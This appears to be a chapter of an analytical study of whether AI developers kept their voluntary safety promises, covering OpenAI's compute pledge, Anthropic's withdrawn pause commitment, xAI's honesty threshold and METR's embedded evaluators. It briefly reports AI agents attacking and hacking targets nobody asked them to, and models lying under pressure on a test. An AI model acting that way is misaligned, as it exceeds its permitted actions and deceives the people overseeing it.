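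A low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise either. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company that signed it and never built such a model could have kept its promise without taking any action. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its main model at the end of 2024, whichever text it had signed.

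### Earlier and later signers

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The earlier group had two extra months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the commitments suited the earlier group's business better.

The data support this explanation over the idea that early signers were more sincere. Six of the seven early signers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most advanced models, and those six had the highest scores in the study. The other early signer, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. Without Inflection, the early group's average would be 74.4%. The kind of company therefore seems to have mattered more than when it signed. The order of signing also does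 not show which companies were most eager, because the White House approached a small group before the rest.

All the leading American developers signed, and their scores ranged from 66.7% to 83.3%. Scores across all sixteen companies ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. A listener who knew only that a company had signed could have predicted very little about how much evidence it would later produce.

*MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress in 2024, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found that companies had made progress on testing models and marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and public reporting. The two assessments broadly agree, though both rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

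### Safety frameworks after Seoul

One promise made at Seoul in May 2024, to publish a safety framework, is easier to score because a company either has done it or has not. The deadline was the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have published one. As of its December 2025 update, 12 of the 20 signers had done so, including ten of the original sixteen and two of the four that joined later, Magic and NVIDIA. The other eight were by then about ten months late.

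METR also recorded which of nine elements each framework contained:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Provisions for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
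| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they might change their frameworks, but not all said when they would stop. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contained all nine elements. These six are half of the companies with a framework but less than a third of those that signed the Seoul text. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, although setting thresholds was one of the text's main commitments.

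Two companies can include the same element in their frameworks but differ greatly in how much they promise. OpenAI states in its framework that it does not deploy models that reach its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could ignore them without breaking its word. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others concentrate on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. A company with a narrow or conditional framework has still met the requirement to publish one.

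The number of frameworks had grown considerably since August 2024, when METR's first edition compared three. The pledge may have contributed to the growth, but companies also had a legal reason to write frameworks, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish one and comply with it. The duty to comply supplies some of the outside pressure that Responsible Care lacked, which makes a clear threshold more believable than in a purely voluntary document.

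### Ratings that use other standards

Researchers have rated AI companies in several other ways, some of which Wang and colleagues review. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, including what data and computing power they used and how their models affect society. Other teams have compared companies' practices with British government recommendations or with risk management guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

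Most of these ratings do not measure whether a company kept its promises. A company that keeps its training data secret may deserve a low transparency score, but it has not broken a promise if it never pledged to reveal the data. To measure whether promises were kept, a rating has to take its criteria from what the company signed, as Wang and colleagues' does.

Ratings of either kind can make future promises more credible by making breaches easier to notice. Some evidence for this comes from Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a study that used internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups to examine the 2018 index. It found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use to pressure companies.

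Companies may learn to improve their scores without improving their conduct. Wang and colleagues considered it fair to rely on company documents because companies could then control their own scores. But a company could also gain points by publishing a page about something it had done for years, or by describing a small programme in generous terms. ESG ratings are a discouraging precedent, since they were higher for the Business Roundtable signatories, even though those companies had the worse records of violations.

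### What the companies would have done anyway

Even a perfect score would not show that a pledge had changed anything. OpenAI published its system card on GPT-4's risks four months before it promised the White House to test its models and report on their safety, so some of its 83.3% score reflects practices it already had. The score is still useful to a listener who wants to know what OpenAI is like, but it is a poor measure of what the commitments achieved.

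King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with more than a thousand firms that stayed out, using reports that both groups had to file by law. They also had data from before the programme began. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and only at one date. No public register records how often AI companies test their models or how well they guard the weights.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by applying the same 30 indicators to documents the companies published before July 2023 and to developers that never signed. If signatories' scores rose much more than other developers' scores, the pledge would be a plausible cause. Self-selection would remain a problem, since companies already planning to publish more would have found it easier to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to report what it has done, for example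 after six months, and that the reports make clear what the company changed because of its promise.

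## Case histories of promises and later conduct

Companies scored an average of 53.3% on the White House commitments, but that score is based on what they published, so it doesn't show what happened inside a company when a promise became hard to keep. A few promises can be traced from announcement to outcome through company documents and accounts from staff and critics.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

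In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. It attached no escape clause, but it gave no timetable within the four years, provided no formula for calculating the 20%, and named no outside party to check compliance.

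The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

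Even that figure does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due about 4% during its ten months, but if most of the total was due in the fourth year, 1% to 2% was on schedule.

In their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), US senators asked whether the company planned to honour its pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would. Altman posted that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", and OpenAI maintained that it had never promised the computing power to one team.

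The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. It dedicated the computing power to a problem that the company expected many teams to work on. But that problem was controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. By 2024, the pledge covered safety in general, so OpenAI could count the product safety work it had originally treated as separate.

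OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" was smaller than it sounded, because it excluded anything the company acquired after July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then, it had to provide 20 units over four years, an average of 5 a year. If its supply later grew to 1,000 units, those 5 would be only 0.5% of it. The four years end in July 2027, and only OpenAI has the figures needed to tell whether it is keeping the promise.

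OpenAI lost some credibility over the pledge and faced questions from senators, and Leike complained about computing power when he resigned. The company faced no formal penalty. A listener in 2023 could reasonably have taken the pledge as evidence that OpenAI was worried about superintelligence, since Sutskever was making it his main research focus. The pledge was much weaker evidence of how managers would divide scarce chips between research and products.

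### Anthropic's undertaking to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), and Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate independently.

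The central promise was that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Anthropic (2023) also described how it would carry this out:

- It would test models every three months, and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods.
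- The tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute.
- If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. Unless the test proved overly cautious, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place.
- Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

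Anthropic could loosen the policy's restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental.

Over the next two and a half years, Anthropic amended the policy several times:

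| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a wider escape clause |
| March 2025 | New thresholds for models more dangerous than those requiring ASL-3 safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Theft by sophisticated insiders removed from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop |
| 24 February 2026 | Undertaking to pause removed |
| 2 April 2026 | Clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause if it chooses |

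The wider escape clause mattered most before 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. This is much more likely than a rogue state threatening imminent catastrophe, so the promise to pause already depended on competitors' behaviour well before Anthropic removed it.

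Anthropic also promised in 2023 that before training any ASL-3 model, it would define the capabilities for the next safety level, ASL-4, and the tests for them. It only partly kept this promise. The March 2025 amendment described some of the capabilities, but by then the company had stopped specifying its tests in advance. According to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

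### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and a single company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards. It also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

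Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

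Karnofsky's account shows a weakness in promises that take effect when a threshold is crossed, if the company that made the promise also measures whether that has happened. Suppose a company would lose 10 units of value by declaring the threshold crossed, and 30 by falsely denying it if outsiders proved the denial false. If the chance of proof is 20%, the expected loss from denial is 6, so a company that cared only about these losses would deny it. A longer promised pause would make denial more tempting. Better outside testing would help, because the company would expect to lose more by denying than by declaring once the chance of proof exceeded one in three.

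Karnofsky also regretted the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and wrote that the company was responsible for it. The company's own documents had encouraged that reading. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

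One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that people had relied on the promise when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. The original document did include the right to amend it, but a reader who had been told to expect incremental changes had little reason to expect Anthropic to remove the central promise.

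Anthropic does not appear to have broken its promise to pause. It wrote in 2026 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others carried on. It withdrew the promise openly, through the process it had described. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for giving up hard commitments, but thought doing so openly showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, but agreed that honesty about the company's constraints was preferable.

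The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying highly capable models if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that they are safe. The company also promises to delay them if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and expects that it often won't have enough information to be sure. Neither promise applies if one strong competitor has poor safeguards.

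When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, people who had taken it seriously trusted the company less. Williams and Freund were less concerned than others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. But anyone who had considered the promise binding had reason to have less confidence in Anthropic's other promises too.

### A promise that Anthropic kept

The same policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached ASL-3. Anthropic activated them in May 2025, before it had established that the risk was high, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite supporting a randomised trial.

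The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had to build them into its products, keep their running costs down, and persuade companies that resold its models to use them. Customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, and staff had to decide who deserved an exemption. Karnofsky believed the company would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy, though he was unsure whether it had been worth the effort.

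Anthropic's use of the safeguards is better evidence of concern than its original announcement, because it accepted a continuing cost when it could have argued that the threshold had not been crossed. But it called the cost "reasonable", and the safeguards also protected it from blame if someone misused a model. Karnofsky, who judged that the policy made the difference, is an insider who helped design it.

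Anthropic's record on the security half of the promise is less impressive. The company had promised to make its model weights hard to steal, but an amendment that removed sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to guard against took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards. Karnofsky thought protecting the weights from such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic still probably did more than the narrower standard required, because it limited how quickly data could leave its network, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal.

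Anthropic also kept a smaller promise, made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, according to its history of the policy. It did so even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required a similar analysis.

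### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the White House commitments of July 2023, Google promised to publish reports, including safety evaluation results, on all new significant public releases of models within the agreement's scope. The commitments set no deadline for these reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without such a report. It published a short model card 22 days later, on 16 April, and more detailed information later.

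Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. That distinction might be reasonable for a small trial, but within days Google made the model available to ordinary users of its Gemini app. A safety report is most useful before people start using a model, so the delay defeated much of the report's purpose, even if Google complied with the wording of its promise.

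In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks. Google may well have tested the model thoroughly, but outsiders could not judge this until it published the results. The company's only visible penalty was bad publicity.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026. Google's safety framework called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project, the watchdog group that published Gallagher's account, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that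 the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing and the jump in performance make this plausible but do not prove it. In both cases Google's defence depended on how it classified the release, and the promise left that choice to Google.

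### xAI's honesty threshold

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. The August version set an unusually precise limit. To meet xAI's standard for deployment, a model could lie no more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

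One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher countered that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that writes and runs code, since it can act without close supervision. Readers of the threshold would also have found the exemption hard to anticipate.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the threshold makes sense only if it is a rate of dishonesty.) On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three percentage points in either direction. The result met the threshold without giving much assurance that the true rate was below 50%.

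The threshold was also lenient, since a model could lie in almost half of the test cases and still meet it. But because it was precise, xAI's conduct was much easier to judge than OpenAI's. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%, while people inside OpenAI could not agree on what 20% meant. xAI was criticized for releasing the coding model but suffered no apparent commercial or legal penalty.

### Musk and the pause letter

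Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which he signed. The press learned about the company in April, and Musk launched it publicly in July. Critics concluded that he had wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up.

Read literally, the pause letter that Musk signed is consistent with his founding of xAI. The proposed six-month pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it did not rule out founding companies or building weaker models. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after the six months had ended, and the company's own test results put it behind GPT-4. Musk could also have believed that AI was dangerous, that a pause would help, and that without one he should build a safer competitor. He had warned about AI for years before founding xAI.

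On this reading, Musk did not contradict himself, but his signature is still weak evidence of concern. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI while leaving a new company free to catch up. An unconcerned founder in Musk's position would therefore have had a strong reason to sign, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. His earlier warnings are better evidence of his beliefs, because he made many of them before he had an AI company to promote.

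### Support for regulation and lobbying on particular bills

An executive who says AI needs regulation has not yet accepted any particular rule. A position on a bill is more informative because legislators might act on it.

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want strict rules for future systems and light ones for GPT-3. But Altman called for regulation in public, and the public didn't learn that OpenAI had also asked for less of it until *Time* published the paper in June 2023.

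California's Senate Bill 1047 was a harder test of developers' public statements. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. This view is reasonable, since fifty states' rules could conflict. But it also carried little risk of regulation for OpenAI in the near term, because Congress was not close to passing a comparable law.

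Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047, including one to weaken the state's powers to penalise companies before any harm occurred. After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill. His support was more informative than his signature on the pause letter, because the bill would have covered xAI's future models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

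A year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which required large developers to have safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that followed certain federal or European arrangements as compliant with the state's rules.

Anthropic's conduct after the endorsement complicates its record. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirements. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. As a result, Anthropic's detailed promises remained voluntary and only vague ones were legally enforceable. Anthropic said it used separate documents to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk.

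A company that feared competitors would ignore voluntary promises had a reason to put its strongest promises under the law, where breaking them would carry a penalty. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the nearly $20 billion that Gallagher gave as Anthropic's annual revenue.

AI developers split more openly over later bills. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, another law requiring safety frameworks. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation is better evidence of his priorities than of OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favoured AI safeguards. The donation was costly, but the rules those candidates favoured might also benefit Anthropic commercially.

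Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic cannot keep its strongest promises because competitors will not match them, then by its own reasoning it should push harder for laws that bind everyone. They acknowledge that it has taken some steps and that the political climate makes this difficult.

### Which wording went with keeping the promise

The table compares the main promises by four features of their wording.

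| Promise | Measurable trigger or amount | Deadline | Named outside checker | Right to amend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | A percentage, with no formula | Four years, no milestones | None | Not mentioned | Large reported shortfall; OpenAI says it is keeping the promise |
| Anthropic's pause | Tests run by the company | Before training or release | None | Yes | Withdrawn |
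| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Tests run by the company | Before training or release | None | Yes | Kept, with narrower security |
| Google's safety reports | "Significant" releases | None | None | Not mentioned | Published late |
| xAI's honesty limit | 50% on a public test | Before release | None | Yes | Not applied to one model; narrowly met by another |

Measurable triggers made failures easier to see but did not ensure that companies kept their promises. xAI had the clearest numerical threshold and released a model that exceeded it within a week. OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026 over a trigger defined in words. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were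 meant only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI had no robust way to test for such autonomy.

Precise deadlines can make a careful company look worse than a vague one. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. A tally of breaches would include this delay but might omit OpenAI's much larger reported shortfall, which was never clearly overdue. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. The new deadline was easier to meet, so meeting it would be weaker evidence of effort.

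None of the promises in the table named an outside checker with the power to decide whether the company had complied, so these cases cannot show how much difference one would make. But a checker might matter, because without one, Google decided what counted as a new model, xAI decided which models its limit covered, and OpenAI decided what its own framework meant.

Anthropic had the right to amend both a promise that it kept and one that it withdrew. The difference seems to be better explained by how much the company stood to lose by keeping each promise. It could install the ASL-3 safeguards and continue selling its models, but keeping the promise to pause might have meant falling behind for years. Karnofsky drew a similar lesson, that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A company that followed his advice would keep more of its promises, but partly because it would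 promise less.

With so few cases, an apparent pattern could easily be a coincidence. Suppose a company makes six promises and keeps three, and that three of the six have deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three promises it kept were exactly the three with deadlines. A researcher who checked four unrelated features in this way would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

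These cases are also unlikely to be typical. Journalists and watchdogs investigate disputed promises more often than those a company quietly keeps, and most information about successful safeguards comes from the companies themselves. Three of the five promises in the table come from Anthropic or Google, which both published enough about their models and policies for outsiders to notice the problems. A company that had promised nothing specific could have behaved worse without appearing in the table.

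## The 2026 calls to slow down and what the firms did next

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed slower AI development, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. By early December, outsiders could compare these statements with twelve weeks of the firms' decisions about evaluators, share sales, new models and agreements with governments.

### What the executives promised alone

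In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

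Amodei also had a reason to publish that was unrelated to concern. Anthropic was under intense media attention that week over Jacob Coxon's resignation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). An unconcerned chief executive might also have wanted to answer Coxon, so the essay is weaker evidence of concern than it would have been in a quiet week.

In the essay, Amodei asked for less than a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Under this definition, a company can keep training and releasing models without contradicting him.

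Anthropic promised to take only one of his three steps on its own, the use of embedded evaluators. Legal obstacles meant that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support, and agreements with authoritarian governments were further off. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, he thought a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons was the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement even harder.

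Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would use them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That statement is useful because it makes it harder for OpenAI to blame Washington if the company does nothing. OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

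Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call. An endorsement alone does not commit a company to anything, so outsiders have nothing to check later.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms each choose whether to slow down or keep racing. A firm that races alone takes customers from its rival and earns 9, while the rival earns 1. Each firm earns 6 if both race and 5 if both slow down, because slower progress delays revenue. An unconcerned firm cares only about these earnings. A concerned firm also subtracts the harm it expects from a disaster, which is 5 if one firm races and 6 if both do. The second racer adds little to the danger because one racing firm is enough to cause a disaster.

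| Firm's type and choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, slows down | 5 | −4 |
| Concerned, races | 4 | 0 |
| Unconcerned, slows down | 5 | 1 |
| Unconcerned, races | 9 | 6 |

The unconcerned firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. The concerned firm prefers to slow down if its rival does, but otherwise prefers to race. Both types therefore race when the rival is racing, so continued racing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart.

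Calling for a joint slowdown doesn't distinguish a concerned firm from an unconcerned one either, because both have a reason to make one. The concerned firm hopes to raise its payoff from 0 to 5, while the unconcerned firm hopes to raise its own from 6 to 9 by continuing to race after its rival slows down.

The concerned firm also won't slow down first unless it thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is above 80%. If that chance is p, slowing down is worth 5p − 4(1 − p), or 9p − 4, and racing is worth 4p, so the two are equal when p is 80%. A chief executive who was 70% sure that the others meant what they said on 12 September would keep racing.

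A binding agreement would distinguish the two types. If inspectors could guarantee that both firms slowed down, the concerned firm would gain 5 by signing and the unconcerned firm would lose 1.

This test works less well for the leading firm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow, and that it was profitable and preparing to sell shares. An agreement that preserved its lead might be worth 7 to such a firm even if it did not fear AI, in which case it would sign as readily as a concerned firm. Support for binding limits is therefore more informative when it comes from a company that is behind, or when the limits would let competitors catch up.

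Evaluators can also distinguish concerned firms from unconcerned ones, provided that they report how fast each firm is moving. Suppose each firm initially sees a 60% chance that its rival will slow down. Both types then race, with an expected payoff of 2.4 for a concerned firm and 7.8 for an unconcerned one. Now suppose that both firms admit evaluators, which lowers each firm's payoff by 1. Two concerned firms might become 90% confident that the other will slow down, and each would then expect a net payoff of 3.1 from slowing down. But the evaluators would expose an unconcerned firm, and its rival would race, leaving the unconcerned firm with 5, so only a concerned firm gains from admitting evaluators.

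### Whether the evaluators arrived

Amodei's promise was fairly specific. As Nolan reported, evaluators would have a permanent place inside Anthropic, see whatever its own risk-assessment teams could see, and publish their findings without the company editing them. They would also have offices, access badges and company laptops.

Anthropic kept the promise quickly. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July.

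Press reports described the terms differently. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) said that METR's six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) said that Anthropic could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both accounts were largely right, because METR's first report included its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

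Some of this access predated the promise. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and its staff had begun studying the company's pace of development on 12 August, a month before the essay. The evaluators' access is therefore weaker evidence of a change in Anthropic's priorities than it seems. But a public promise of permanent access makes it more embarrassing for Anthropic to end the arrangement.

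In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was too small, too weak and too close to Anthropic to check it effectively. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of them. Gyges added that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had.

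Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but Gyges is right that METR has no regulator's powers behind it and cannot order Anthropic to stop anything. Even without that power, evaluators can make a company's statements more credible if they find out what the company is doing and tell the public.

METR's record on independence is better than its social ties would suggest. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its later study of the company's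 pace, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

Altman's promise to match Anthropic is harder to assess, because the Associated Press's report of it mentions no evaluator, starting date or right to publish. METR had already tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents and investigated the July incident. But permanent evaluators would be present whenever a company did something embarrassing, while a single investigation might end before then. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom linked the dismissals to communications with METR. This gave outsiders another reason to want the terms of Altman's promise in writing.

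### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, in a story about METR's study, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. ABC News carried the story as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

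Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
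| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have been slower or faster. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

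METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and that guess is right, the pace would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So Anthropic would probably speed up even if its managers changed nothing, and slowing down would take a deliberate decision, such as limiting how much research its models do.

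The word "despite" in the Associated Press summary is somewhat unfair to Amodei. METR measured progress since October 2025, and only the last seven weeks of that period came after the essay. Amodei had also given the acceleration as his first reason for wanting to slow down. METR's finding therefore supports his description of the problem, but it is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic acted on it.

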